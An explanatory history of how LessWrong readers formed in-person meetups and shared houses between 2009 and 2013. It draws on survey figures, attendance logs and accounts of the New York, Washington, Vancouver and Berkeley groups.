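# LessWrong meetups and the growth of in-person rationalist communities, 2009–2013

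## How did readers of a website begin to meet, and how many did?

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky opened it in February 2009, and within a few years some of its readers were holding in-person gatherings, which they called meetups, in dozens of cities. Some participants became friends, shared houses or found jobs at non-profits close to the site, and participants came to speak of a rationalist community. "Rationalist" here means a member of the circle around LessWrong and has little to do with the philosophical school of rationalism.

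LessWrong was an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality that began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. Yudkowsky wrote long series of essays there, which readers call the Sequences, about probability, evidence and how thinking goes wrong. The essays moved with him to LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. The Sequences gave strangers a common vocabulary, though many readers had read only some of them. In the site's 2011 survey, 23% of respondents said they had read nearly all of them.

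Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit he had helped to found. It aimed to make sure that machines would be safe if they one day became more intelligent than people. It also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SIAI people appear in most of the early meetup notices, as hosts or guests.

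### The first gatherings

Meetups are slightly older than LessWrong. In December 2008, Yudkowsky (2008) posted *Bay Area Meetup Wed 12/10 @8pm* to remind readers of Overcoming Bias about their second regular meeting, at a workshop space in Menlo Park, California. One attendee would present some ideas on defining intelligence, and anyone else could bring a paper to pass around or a video to show. Eight weeks after LessWrong opened, Anna Salamon (2009) invited Bay Area readers to meet again in *Bay area OB/LW meetup, today, Sunday, March 29, at 5pm*. Yudkowsky commented under the post on getting home at 4:08 the next morning. New York readers also began meeting in 2009, and theirs is the oldest local chapter, according to LessWrong's *Meetups & Local Communities (topic)*.

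Elsewhere in 2009, meetups were often arranged around visitors. That October, readers around Boston gathered at a Starbucks to meet a group of guests that included SIAI people (*Boston Area Less Wrong Meetup*, 2009). A week later, Michael Vassar, SIAI's president, was due at a physics festival in Waterloo, Ontario, with another LessWrong reader. They would hold a meetup there only if at least two more people replied to *Waterloo, ON, Canada Meetup* (2009).

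Vassar then set out to do this systematically. In the autumn of 2009 he announced a tour through Boston, Philadelphia, New Orleans and several Florida cities in *Less Wrong / Overcoming Bias meet-up groups*. He hoped to find thriving groups there, and where there were none he meant to "seed their precipitation from the local populace". He also had an institutional interest, since if things went well, SIAI would keep those cities in mind and they might one day host a conference.

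The replies to Vassar suggest why a reader might want company. One reader, in New Orleans, found the town "somewhat intellectually isolating at times" and hoped to meet others with similar interests. Another had already gone to a New York bakery that an online calendar listed as the meeting place, but found nobody there because the group had outgrown it and moved.

### Readers start their own

In early 2011 Salamon tried to get meetups started without a visitor. Her post *Starting a LW meet-up is easy* (2011) consists mostly of four steps. The organiser picks a time, chooses a café, pub or classroom that is not too noisy, announces both on the site about a week ahead, and turns up with a sign. If nobody comes, the organiser has only spent a few hours with a book in a restaurant. Salamon added that talking face to face would make people better rationalists and LessWrong a stronger community,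 but she offered no evidence for this. She also said that lurkers (people who read without posting) were welcome.

One commenter asked whether anybody needed such instructions, since a regular reader could work them out alone. Others replied that they had needed them, because it helped to learn that there was nothing more to know and to get something like permission to go ahead. A reader in Winnipeg had a harder worry, whether anyone else in the city read the site.

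Another commenter posted traffic figures for the larger cities. Over the previous year LessWrong had drawn 56,788 visits from London, 41,422 from New York, 29,036 from San Francisco and 24,199 from Melbourne. Of the twelve cities with the most traffic, all but Seattle, Sydney and Helsinki had a meetup. The commenter thought that anywhere with more than 5,000 visitors a year could support one. The figures are rough (the thread is unclear on whether they count people or visits, and Toronto appeared twice by mistake), but they gave would-be organisers a reason to expect that people would come. Organisers also had reports that eight and then twelve people had attended the first Melbourne meetings, and about sixteen a recent one in London. Meetups had worked in Tel Aviv, Jerusalem and Athens too, as others told a commenter who thought the idea was probably futile outside the United States and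 Britain.

Readers also used the thread to organise. Several lacked the karma (points that users award one another) then needed to publish a new post, so they asked for upvotes in order to announce a meeting. Helsinki readers settled on a date in March. Would-be organisers from Houston, Atlanta, Waterloo and Dorset commented, and all four places later appeared in the site's meetup announcements. Some of these groups might have started anyway, but the order of events is consistent with the post having helped.

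By April the notices had become a nuisance to some. On the 11th a reader posted the question "Do meetups really have to go on the front page?", which drew 54 comments, according to the archive at GreaterWrong, a mirror of the site. By May there were roundup posts that gathered the notices together, and the links beneath *Starting a LW meet-up is easy* preserve their headings. The three from May 2011 make a convenient sample of one month. They cover at least fifteen places in eight countries:

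- in the United States, Washington, Minneapolis, Houston and North Carolina
- in Canada, Ottawa, Toronto and British Columbia
- in Britain and Ireland, London, Edinburgh and Dublin
- further afield, Buenos Aires, Bangalore, Auckland and Melbourne
- a Cambridge, which could be the English or the American one

Later headings add Shanghai, Moscow, São Paulo, Budapest, Hyderabad, Sofia and Tokyo, all before the summer of 2013.

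The list of places that met on a fixed schedule is a stricter measure than announcements, which prove only that somebody meant to hold a meeting. On 8 October 2011, *Weekly LW Meetups*, the site's Friday overview, listed fourteen such places, of which only London and Oxford were outside North America. The *Weekly LW Meetups* of 13 December 2013 listed twenty-one, including Berlin, Brussels, Vienna, Melbourne, London and Cambridge in England. The number of steady groups therefore grew by half in a little over two years, far more slowly than the number of new city names suggests. Ten of the original fourteen remained on the list, San Francisco, Irvine, Oxford and Ottawa had dropped off, and eleven others had joined.

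The newly announced groups show the same churn. In the second half of 2013 the site announced "new" meetups in at least seventeen places, from Lyon and Zagreb to Saskatoon and Mumbai. These included Phoenix, Urbana-Champaign and St Petersburg, which had all appeared in announcements in 2012. Other groups were just starting. The *Weekly LW Meetups* of February 2013 listed the first meeting in Frankfurt, and the *Weekly LW Meetups* of May 2013 listed the third in both Vienna and Bratislava.

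### Counting the people

The best source for numbers of people is the site's own survey, which the blogger Scott Alexander, then one of its most popular writers, ran most years. It was voluntary and open to anyone who saw the post. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* lists 166 respondents in May 2009, 1,090 in 2011, 1,195 in 2012 and 1,636 in 2013. Turnout is a poor guide to the size of the readership because the surveys stayed open for different lengths of time (33 days in 2011, 23 in 2012 and 40 in 2013).

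All three of the later surveys asked about meetups.

| Survey | Responses | Had been to a meetup | Had not | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 231 | not published | 23.4% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 320 | 834 | 27.7% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 466 | 1,134 | 29.1% |

The published share for 2012 is 27% because its base includes people who skipped the question. The 2011 figure of 23.4% is consistent only with a base of about 990 people, presumably those who answered. The 2013 total combines 307 people who had been to meetups "once or a few times" with 159 who went regularly.

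The 2013 survey also asked about physical interaction with the community, and 94 people answered "all the time", 179 "sometimes" and 1,316 "no". The 273 who reported some interaction made up 17% of respondents. Comparing this with the previous year's 27% doesn't show a trend, because the earlier question asked whether people had ever attended a meetup. Someone who went to a single meetup in 2010 would count as an attender in every later survey but might well say "no" to a question about contact now. A person who shared a house with other readers but never went to a meetup would report contact but not attendance.

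Answers to the repeated survey question, whether respondents had ever been to a meetup, show a modest rise. Part of this may be accumulation, since a person's answer can change from no to yes but not back. But only about 40% of the 2013 respondents had taken an earlier survey, so accumulation may not explain all of it. By the end of 2013, at least 466 people had been to a meetup, if they answered honestly.

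The true number exceeded this minimum by an unknown amount. A questionnaire on a website misses people who have stopped visiting it. In 2012, some people close to the community had not heard of the survey until Alexander mentioned it, including one who mostly just went to meetups. The percentages, however, are probably too high. People who fill in a long survey are keener than the average visitor, so the share of all LessWrong readers who had ever met another one must have been well under 29%.

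### Two ordinary groups

The Washington meetup is unusually well documented because one member decided to keep a record. In *Proposal: Tracking meetup attendance and activities*, Lin (2012) suggested in December 2012 that the group log who came each week and what they did. Others on the mailing list objected to recording names, since anyone on the internet could read the list, and the group settled on head counts. An organiser later deleted a post that broke this rule.

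The first five entries of 2013 list 7, 5, 4, 6 and 7 people. Through the end of March, attendance ranged from three to nine and averaged about six. It then grew. Twelve people came on 7 July, a record at the time, and fifteen came on each of the last two Sundays of December. Attendance averaged close to ten in the second half of the year. The log doesn't include names, so it is unclear whether the same people kept coming, although retention was one of the things Lin wanted to track.

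Their meetings mixed exercises, talks and a great many board games, and dinner usually followed. At the first meeting in the log, they guessed the sizes and masses of objects to test their calibration (how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy), and found they were much better at judging size. Other weeks had introductions to economics, a book exchange, lessons in the constructed language Lojban, and a session of tracing one's own beliefs back to their doubtful origins. Hanson came twice as a guest speaker. Planned topics often gave way to conversation. On two consecutive Sundays in October, a discussion of jobs and goals never really got started, with three people present the first time and five the second.

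Vancouver's group was smaller. In *Excessive Navel Gazing* (October 2014), Evan Gaensbauer, one of its organisers, estimated from his own observation and memory that a normal meetup had grown from about four people in 2012 to six to eight by 2014. The number who came at least sometimes had grown from 10–15 to 20–40. They met about twice a month, at a bagel shop or in somebody's home. Of the mailing list's 74 members, 19 had attended in the past year. By his account, the group's survival may have depended on a single organiser for at least eighteen months.

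Gaensbauer also mentions that the organisers usually did not post their meetups on LessWrong, because none of them could remember when a post there had last brought in somebody who would not have heard anyway. New people came through friends, universities and neighbouring groups such as the local transhumanists. A survey on the site would largely miss a group like that, so the worry about an undercount is not just theoretical.

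Washington and Vancouver are only two groups, the ones where someone kept records, but their size fits the survey. If the 159 regular attenders of 2013 had been spread evenly over the twenty-one places with a fixed schedule, each would have had seven or eight. The typical local group could fit around a café table, and a group that small could easily lapse. Four of the twenty-one (Brussels, Madison, Salt Lake City and Waterloo) had stopped meeting by 2017, judging by the entries in LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong meetups (deprecated)*.

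In spring 2026, Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, and the LessWrong team advertised meetups in more than 180 cities (*Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026*, 2026). *Meetups Everywhere 2023* (2023) listed 183 cities. The successor network is therefore much larger than the 2013 one, but it was only about as large in 2026 as in 2023.

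## Why did the New York group become the model for others?

New York was the exception among these small groups. In March 2011 its organiser, who wrote as Cosmos, published a case study on LessWrong about how the group had grown. Salamon had told readers earlier that year how to hold a first meeting, and Cosmos now explained how a series of meetings had turned into a circle of friends. Cosmos also urged readers in other cities to build the same thing.

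### From one evening to three weekly groups

Like many groups in 2009, the New York group began with a visitor. Robin Hanson was in New York for a conference on prediction markets (markets in which people bet on future events), and on 24 April he organised a gathering of readers. About fifteen people came during the evening. Cosmos handed out business cards and started a mailing list, and Jasen Murray, who was keenest to continue, became the organiser.

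At first Murray chose times and places as he went along. In August he promised to be at a fixed place and time twice a month, for at least two hours. Several people liked his company enough that they began to come every time.

Murray left in April 2010 for a job at SIAI, and Cosmos took over. The group then began meeting weekly, with games every second week. Most meetings moved from a diner to a private home, where members didn't have to put up with noise or order food. Discussions were now supposed to address specific problems instead of general theory, and members temporarily banned discussion of advanced AI, which was the subject SIAI worked on. In June they added strategy sessions for anyone who wanted help planning their life, and Cosmos began greeting people with hugs.

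Growth picked up in October 2010. Cosmos told everyone on the mailing list to reply or be removed, partly to find out how many people there really were. More women came to what had been an almost entirely male group. Members set weekly goals and had to admit to the group when they missed one. By March 2011 the group had outgrown its usual venue and was splitting into three, each with its own weekly meeting. Andrew Rettek's group, at Columbia University, would teach newcomers about cognitive biases (systematic errors in thinking). Cosmos's would work on self-development, and Zvi Mowshowitz's would keep to discussions and games. Members could go to any of them.

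LessWrong Wiki's *NYC meetup group* (2018) gives the same history almost word for word, so it doesn't independently confirm it. But Cosmos wrote in *NYC Rationalist Community* (2010), shortly before the change of organiser, that weekly meetups had already been running for several months. If that is right, weekly meetings were not one of the April reforms and can't explain what followed the reforms.

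### The organiser's explanation

Cosmos's account of why this worked starts with one person's commitment. If somebody is certain to be there, others can come without first agreeing on a date. (Asking everyone for their preferences, Cosmos warned, mostly leads to indecision. It is better to name a time and see who objects.)

Friendship kept people coming. Members went camping and sang karaoke together, and nearly all the growth came from friends they brought along rather than from new readers of the site. Rationality was not the main attraction, by Cosmos's own account, but it mattered because members trusted one another's reasoning, so one person's discovery about exercise or therapy spread quickly. Large discussions were enjoyable but rarely changed anyone's mind. Conversations between two or three people, or four at most, were more productive, and those who had practised something in a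 small group could then teach it to everyone else.

Other participants' comments fit parts of this. In a comment on the 2010 post, a regular described the New York group as "a social group, with a slightly intellectual bent", and not an attempt to recreate LessWrong in person. He was replying to someone who had found a Santa Barbara meetup largely a waste of time, and who compared it to listening to college students who had never played serious sport repeat what they had heard on television about a professional game. A meetup that offers only talk about the site's ideas may well disappoint people who have already read them, though this visitor was describing a single visit and hadn't expected to get on with the crowd.

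The case study is weak evidence of cause and effect. Its author ran the group, loved it and wanted others to copy it. The results are "self-reported levels of fun and happiness", without figures, and the case study includes no comparison with a group that did things differently. Several changes happened at once, so nobody can tell whether the hugs, the private home or the ban on AI talk made the difference. The case study also leaves out people who had stopped coming. According to a comment under it, they rarely gave reasons, and the commenter had no good data on them. New York also had advantages that an organiser elsewhere could not copy, such as its size and its subway, both of which Cosmos listed as reasons to move there. Readership alone is a poor explanation, however, since London had sent the site more visits.

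In the comments, Yudkowsky argued that rationality made members more attractive as partners, and pointed to the couples that had formed. A sceptic replied that a close-knit group of like-minded people would produce couples even if all they had in common was bad breath. The same objection can be made about the members' happiness. Cosmos attributed it mostly to friendship, which leaves open how much of the benefit came from rationality.

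### Yudkowsky's letter

In April 2011, after his first visit to the New York group, Yudkowsky published *Epistle to the New York Less Wrongians*, a letter he had sent its members. He called them the first group of LessWrong-style rationalists to form a real community, and admitted that he had only understood how much fun mattered after seeing them.

Vassar had worried that the group was losing sight of rationality and of improving the world, and that members might wonder what rationality gave them that a fashionable diet did not. Yudkowsky was less worried after he met them. He answered that people use rationality to judge which self-improvement techniques are worth trying. Most groups so open to odd ways of living, he said, "would have started trying to read each other's auras by now". But he expected the group's success to attract people who wanted the results and doubted that rationality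 had much to do with them. He predicted that if the group became too large and not reasonable enough, it would splinter at the first serious trouble.

He therefore asked members to track their results systematically, even with few participants, and to compare teaching methods. Otherwise they risked becoming like psychoanalysis, "trying things that sound like good ideas". He distrusted self-improvement as an end in itself because on the West Coast he had heard month after month about somebody's amazing progress without hearing of anything the person had accomplished.

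He advised the group to allow itself a fixed period, perhaps four months, to help a member who was struggling. If by then the person still took more than they gave and made meetings less fun, a committee of three should expel them. He wanted a committee so that no single member could give in to pity. Anyone who scared off newcomers, including a man whose advances put women off, should get an ultimatum or be expelled at once. He reasoned that exile was terrible in a prehistoric band of eighty people, but that someone expelled from a group in a modern city could find plenty of other company.

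New York's own practice seems to have been gentler. A commenter on the case study recalled the group rejecting one person, who had been drinking and disrupting meetings for several weeks. After hours of discussion, members said the person could come if sober, and the person chose not to return.

Readers of the letter disagreed about growth. One thought Yudkowsky was not worried enough about it, because a group whose members averaged nine out of ten for rationality might achieve several times as much per person as one that averaged eight. Another answered that a movement should take everyone above a minimum and let people sort themselves later. This reader also distrusted expelling people for making the group less fun, since it is hard to tell whether someone is incompetent or you just dislike them, and thought it safer to deal with specific problems. A third pointed out that an expelled member's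 friends might leave in protest unless the rules had been clear beforehand.

Someone also wrote a parody, an extract from an imaginary 2031 book about a "deadly cult" whose tribunal expels its members one by one until the last 150 freeze themselves. A commenter asked whether the committee of three would cause "evaporative cooling", the process by which a group grows more extreme as its moderates leave. The parody had a serious point, because a group that expels people for insufficient rationality also loses some of the members most likely to point out its mistakes.

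### Women and unwelcome behaviour

The case study had a section on the shortage of women. Cosmos advised organisers to address the shortage early, work hard to find women who might be interested, and be careful with touchy subjects around newcomers. In the first version, the advice about touchy subjects included a link to an article with "PUA" in its title, short for pickup artist, a man who practises techniques for seducing women.

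One woman replied that women objected to pickup artists, not to frank talk about how social life works, and that Cosmos had confused the two. She wrote that rationalists could start by not portraying women as silly, manipulative and fickle. Cosmos removed the link and promised not to repeat the mistake. Another woman commented that she had never noticed LessWrong readers putting women off. A woman in the New York group thought the remedy was ordinary networking. A friend had invited her, and she knew of others who had come through people they knew. "I don't think you have to paint it pink", she added. Her account supports Cosmos's claim about personal referral better than anything in the case study.

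In the comments on Yudkowsky's letter, one reader described men "swarming" around each woman at meetups. Several others, including one from London, had not seen this, but another confirmed it and said he routinely took part. One commenter said he would prefer a men-only rationalist club because sexual impulses interfere with sound judgement. A few readers thought single-sex groups were worth trying, for instance for women whose teachers had told them that girls were bad at mathematics. Others replied that the purpose was to learn to think clearly despite distractions, and that a club without women would lose half its potential members and much of what they knew. One woman mocked the proposal, then explained that she disliked hearing people announce communities that would exclude her because of her sex. When a man compared the proposed club to a support group for rape victims that might not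 want him there, she accepted the comparison and said she would reconsider her view.

By September 2012 the argument had moved to how people behaved. *How to deal with someone in a LessWrong meeting being creepy* (2012) opens with the case study's point about the gender ratio. It defines creepy behaviour as behaviour that tends to make others feel unsafe or uncomfortable, and says that a person whose conduct bothers a significant part of the group is responsible for changing it. It argues that even people with poor social skills can learn to avoid particular acts, such as unwanted touching, sexual jokes or following someone around. If someone continues after a warning, it says, the whole group must be seen to act.

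Critics called the definition subjective because it made one person responsible for another's feelings. Some also disliked lists of prohibitions, arguing that awkward people behave badly because they don't know anything better to do. But one participant, who described himself as a former "giant creep", credited articles like the ones linked in the post with helping him change, because they spelled out which behaviour was welcome and which was not.

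Another commenter wanted concrete rules, including one that nobody should start a hug unless the other person had already made similar contact. That rule is hard to reconcile with the New York group's practice of greeting people with hugs. Cosmos had presented hugs as both a sign and a cause of friendship, but a newcomer to a room where everyone hugs has not yet agreed to be hugged.

Few women commented in this thread. One woman calculated from the latest survey that fewer than a hundred women used the site, and offered to collect their experiences and publish them anonymously. One instalment of the resulting series, *LW Women Entries* (2013), dealt with creepiness. A commenter worried that addressing a general audience made the problem seem more common than it was, and preferred to tell the individuals concerned what they were doing wrong. These discussions show that some people experienced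 unwelcome behaviour at meetups, but not how often, because no participant counted incidents.

### The model in a booklet

Organisers elsewhere began to borrow from New York as soon as the case study appeared. Readers in Sydney, Helsinki, Cambridge, Ohio and the San Francisco Bay Area commented that they would use it, and one in Texas decided to start a group in Waco instead of complaining about the lack of one. Most of the material in *Less Wrong Meetup Group Resources*, LessWrong's page of advice for organisers, came from the case study. But the page also complicates the idea of putting friendship first. According to the page, meetings on a specific topic did well, while purely social meetups usually drew few people because members found it harder to justify an evening of hanging out than one with a stated purpose.

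SIAI then turned the advice into a 33-page booklet, Kaj Sotala's *How to Run a Successful Less Wrong Meetup* (2012). Sotala wrote nearly all of it under the direction of Luke Muehlhauser, who led the institute, and consulted more than a dozen organisers. The table of contents in *[Draft] How to Run a Successful Less Wrong Meetup* (2012) lists six roles for a group to fill:

- the organiser
- the welcomer
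- the learning coach
- the content provider
- the visionary
- the networker

The six roles come under the heading "How to build your team of heroes". Cosmos had written that a community needs a hero, meaning one person willing to do the work. Dividing the work among six roles makes a group less dependent on that person, but a typical group had only about six people at a well-attended meetup.

Much of the rest also follows New York. Sotala advised organisers to keep members by making the meetup a social group, and included sections on conflicts over status and on norms for honest discussion. Sotala also included nearly twenty games and exercises. In paranoid debating, for example, a group tries to agree on an estimate while one member secretly misleads it, and in rejection therapy people make requests they expect others to refuse. Sotala recommended activities that needed no jargon for newcomers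 who had never read the site.

One reader of the draft, who had started a group in an unlikely place, warned against assigning roles and imposing structure too early, so Sotala added a passage on letting participants get to know each other first. Another reader asked how to build up a group with a very small core. Sotala thought this was an excellent question and had to ask the other readers for ideas, which suggests that advice drawn largely from thriving groups had left out the most common difficulty. The suggestions included putting up flyers at universities and bringing friends along.

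At least one group was still using the booklet two years later. The notice for *Ottawa* (2014) invited members to a pub to work through it and try some of the activities. It is unknown whether the booklet helped such groups. A commenter asked Sotala whether anyone had tested how meetups affected people's happiness or their ability to reach their goals, and the only reply pointed to surveys that ask about attendance and well-being. Those surveys can't show whether meetups make people happier, since happier people may go out more. Apparently nobody had done the measurement Yudkowsky requested.

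### What became of New York's plans

The New York group hoped to grow much larger. In *LessWrong Megameetup* (2012), Tucker announced the second "megameetup" for the East Coast, which the group held that February at a house lent by the organisation Leverage Research. After another megameetup that summer, McCabe added Saturday meetings to the usual Tuesday ones and promised a large party about once a month (*New York Less Wrong*, 2012).

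He also tried to anticipate what would go wrong. Five people in a room can all get to know each other, but this is difficult with fifty and impossible with five hundred. LessWrong had only so many readers in the city, so beyond a certain size the group would have to recruit people who had never heard of it. Leadership of a thousand people would also be worth fighting over, unlike leadership of ten. His possible remedies included a private directory with members' faces, membership fees and formal incorporation, though he expected some to be bad ideas. One reader asked why anybody wanted a community at all. Another urged him to write down goals and predictions in advance and keep detailed notes, so that other groups could learn from the attempt.

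Members had talked of sharing an apartment or loft as early as March 2010. In the autumn of 2013, eight of them moved into a 5,500-square-foot house in Brooklyn, which they named Highgarden, according to *Megameetup on December 13-15th, NYC* (2013). They could open up the ground floor, about a third of the house, for events, and they hoped to make it a community centre. They held self-improvement meetings there every other Sunday and offered beds to visitors for that December's megameetup.

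The weekly group did not keep growing. In November 2017, according to the LessWrong Wiki, between seven and fifteen people came each week, so its largest meetings were about the size of Hanson's gathering in 2009. New York's large annual events lasted better. Its Secular Solstice, a midwinter celebration with no religious content, drew hundreds of people a year from other cities, and the city hosted both a Solstice and an East Coast megameetup in December 2025 (*Solstice Season 2025*, 2025). The splintering that Yudkowsky had predicted does not appear in the group's own history, but the group did lose people as organisers left for California. In *What Is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture* (2017), Mowshowitz complained that moves to Berkeley were "hollowing out" the communities left behind.

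## How did shared houses and Berkeley become the centre?

The New York group was losing members to the San Francisco Bay Area, where LessWrong readers had lived together since 2009. That summer, SIAI began lodging volunteers, whom it called Visiting Fellows, at a house in Santa Clara, in the south of the Bay Area, that residents called Benton House. Ozy Brennan (2025), in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, calls it the first rationalist group house. It was unusual for a group house because SIAI paid for the food and rooms, and fellows stayed for between a week and three months.

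### Life at Benton House

Mike Blume was a physics graduate student in Santa Barbara when Salamon passed through and proposed a meetup. The next day she talked to him about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). She argued that a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving billions of lives does as much good, on average, as saving millions for certain. Blume took leave from his doctorate, moved to Santa Clara for the summer and stayed on. Kaj Sotala, who was himself a fellow at the time, interviewed him there in 2010 and wrote about it as xuenay in *Travel diary, days 38-47*.

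Blume found living with so many people "surprisingly easy". Dishes sometimes went unwashed and the shopping trips were daunting, but he enjoyed putting some food in a pot and feeding ten people, and on other nights somebody else made dinner. When he arrived, the house had one car, a manual that only Salamon could drive, so Blume got his licence at 24. He also looked after the computers and set up a private copy of LessWrong where residents could discuss their projects.

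In *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe*, Alicorn (2017) remembered a fuller house, with about twenty people, bunk beds and several personal cars that residents could borrow more or less whenever they wanted. Both numbers may be right, since fellows came and went.

Nobody told the fellows how to spend their days. Sotala had trouble with this at first but later preferred it. A new points system let people choose their own projects while indicating which ones would be most valuable. Blume had helped with a research paper but decided that others were much better at writing them. He moved on to technical support and then to programming for another resident's start-up. He hoped to find a steady software job and pay for two or three interns' food and housing.

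Former residents gave Brennan similar accounts fifteen years later. One had learned to drive, found a first programming job and played calibration games. Another had written LessWrong posts, started a novel, helped someone immigrate and "once scrambled like thirty eggs in a wok". The 2010 interview makes these recollections more believable because Blume described learning to drive and program while he was still doing it.

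Yudkowsky was not in charge of any of this, and Brennan describes him as distant from community-building efforts, including Benton House. He did, however, try writing his book on rationality there with residents watching, because it was going slowly without the constant feedback he had got as a blogger. This account comes from Sotala's diary, which a commenter quoted under Salamon's call for applicants, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010).

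Vassar compared the house to a university. Blume agreed, and thought its main purpose was to make people more capable, more rational and more aware of how hard a problem existential risk is. Another important goal, he thought, was to start a large, connected group of these people who would keep working on the problem. He also thought the programme needed better ways of making people disciplined and productive. Blume and Sotala both liked living there, but a fellow who left disappointed after two weeks might have described it differently.

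### From Santa Clara to Berkeley

Blume moved to Berkeley before SIAI did. *Room for rent in North Berkeley house*, apparently from July 2010, offered a bedroom in a five-bedroom house that he and two other readers were taking, for about $750 a month plus utilities. The house was half a mile from a train station, and the ride to downtown San Francisco took 25 minutes. The advertiser defended posting this on LessWrong by calling the house "kind of like a year long Less Wrong meetup". One reader replied with a list of spoof posts, including one on why every Less Wrong couple should get a puppy. Another objected that a room listing interests only people about to live nearby, whereas a meetup notice interests the whole community. A third voted for the post anyway, because helping readers meet in person seemed worth a little clutter.

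Lucas Sloan started holding meetups in Berkeley at about the same time, so the town had a regular gathering and a shared house some months before SIAI's fellows left Santa Clara.

In November 2010 Jasen Murray, New York's former organiser, announced in *Bye Bye Benton* that SIAI was moving the programme to a larger and more permanent place in Berkeley. "Nothing is final yet", he wrote, but November would be the last month in the old house in Santa Clara, and he invited readers to a farewell meetup on the 13th. Sloan asked in the comments for a lift from Berkeley, about forty miles away, which suggests one reason a reader without a car might have preferred the new location.

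The next few months are poorly documented. A reader planning to visit in January 2011 couldn't find out where the house had gone or whether it still existed, and learned only that the fellows had temporary arrangements. SIAI didn't explain in its public notices why it chose Berkeley over somewhere closer.

### A meetup of forty people

Seven people came to Sloan's first Berkeley meetup. Eight months later, in March 2011, about forty people came to a meetup there, several times as many as at a typical meetup elsewhere. In *Towards a Bay Area Less Wrong Community*, Sloan (2011) was delighted with the number but found the meetings less satisfying than the first one. He had been hearing from visitors to the New York group and had just read Cosmos's case study. He wrote that the conversations in Berkeley were interesting, but he didn't feel a personal connection with most of the people there,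 including some he had seen many times.

The arithmetic supports him. In a four-hour meeting of forty people, someone who divided the time equally among the other 39 would spend about six minutes with each, assuming that everyone talked in pairs without breaks. If the group met monthly, two people would spend about an hour and a quarter together in a year. With seven people, each pair would have forty minutes per meeting, and in fact all seven had joined in a single conversation.

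According to Sloan, the forty people at the large meetings split into about ten groups of four and kept drifting between them, which made it hard to get to know even a few people well. Meeting only once a month made this harder, as did the habit of discussing high-minded "rational" topics instead of the small talk he thought friendship depended on.

He tried to solve this by holding more meetings. From 23 March he would host a dinner every Wednesday at a Berkeley Starbucks, and from the next day two other organisers would host one every Thursday at Tortuga, a planned community in Mountain View. He kept one larger Saturday meetup a month for newcomers. He expected the weekly dinners to be smaller because nobody would feel obliged to come to any particular one. If each of the forty came to two of the month's eight or so dinners, about ten people would attend each one.

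A commenter objected that people who can always come next week may never come at all, especially if the evening has no topic, so another reader's suggestion of simple themes might help. Sloan called more meetings only a "partial" solution. It is unclear whether they produced the friendships he wanted, but Berkeley still had a meetup in the summer of 2012, though a different person was organising it by then.

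Living together solves Sloan's problem more directly, since housemates meet every day without arranging anything.

### Why Berkeley?

SIAI's presence is only part of the explanation. *The SF Bay Area* (2020), a LessWrong wiki page about the region, dates SIAI's arrival there to February 2005, more than five years before Sloan's first meetup, so its presence in the region was evidently not enough to make Berkeley a centre. The move of late 2010 brought SIAI's fellows to a town where readers already met, and in 2012 CFAR, the new organisation for teaching rationality, gave people another reason to come.

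Jobs outside these organisations also mattered. Someone like Blume could live in Berkeley, look for programming work anywhere between San Francisco and Silicon Valley, and spend his evenings with other LessWrong readers.

High rents explain the shared houses better than the choice of Berkeley. In *Roommate interest and coordination thread*, from the summer of 2012, one reader estimated monthly living costs at $1,250 in Berkeley, $1,200 in New York and $1,100 in Northampton, and expected to save money only in Northampton. Another replied that the likely error in such a budget was larger than the differences. If the estimates are roughly right, Berkeley was no cheaper than New York, and anyone who moved to Berkeley had a reason other than price.

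Some people wanted a shared house to prolong an experience they had already had. A student from Kansas who had attended CFAR's June 2012 camp in Berkeley wrote in the same thread that he wanted a full-time home like it, with open communication and shared experiments in self-improvement, but he assumed that hardly anyone would move to another city mainly to join a household. Another camp attendee liked the idea but was more doubtful. This person had trusted everyone at their camp implicitly, then failed to keep in touch with them, and counted that as evidence against being able to build a lasting community.

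By then Berkeley offered visitors unusual access to people in the movement. *Berkeley visit report* (EvelynM, 2012) described a four-day trip by the organiser of a meetup in Fort Collins, Colorado. She stayed in a shared house and met Muehlhauser, who led SIAI, the organiser of the Berkeley meetup, and Julia Galef, who had come from New York to work with CFAR. That weekend she also went to a housewarming party in San Francisco, where Yudkowsky was present and she counted roughly as many women as men. This differed strikingly from the complaints about meetups in other cities, though it was only one party. She had got in by answering her host's invitation to rationalist women who liked to get things done.

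No one counted the people who moved to the Bay Area in these years. The moves with clear dates were mostly for work, such as Murray's in 2010 and Galef's by 2012. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with readers in the same circles, completed its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013, according to *The SF Bay Area*. People with public jobs are the easiest to trace, so this sample probably understates how many came for friends. *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018) includes an account of the core of Melbourne's group leaving for the Bay Area, but it gives no dates, so some or all of them may have left after 2013.

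### The other houses

Eight shared homes can be placed before the end of 2013 with some confidence.

| House | Place | Earliest date known | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benton House | Santa Clara | summer 2009 (closed November 2010) | about 20 people at its fullest |
| Unnamed | North Berkeley | about July 2010 | five bedrooms |
| Unnamed | Berkeley | summer 2012 | "several" people |
| Winterfell | Manhattan | late 2012 | five people |
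| Leverage Research's house | Oakland | 2013 | unknown |
| "Milvia House" | Berkeley | by August 2013 | unknown |
| Citadel | Somerville, near Boston | September 2013 | six people |
| Highgarden | Brooklyn | autumn 2013 | eight people |

This short list may count some households more than once. The three Berkeley entries could refer to one, two or three houses. The notice for New York's *Winter Solstice Megameetup* (2012) describes Winterfell as a three-storey building that five members had recently taken, and Highgarden may have been the same household after a move. The list also omits houses that nobody wrote about, and a commenter in 2013 described several homes for interns at the Centre for Effective Altruism, in Oxford, as "basically rationalist houses".

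The best-known Berkeley cluster, on Ward Street, is from a later period. Its houses appear in posts from 2017, when residents were trying to rent more of the street and turn it into a neighbourhood. In 2013 the three best-documented private houses were all on the East Coast. Berkeley led at that time because of its organisations and its large meetup, and there is little evidence that it had more shared homes than New York.

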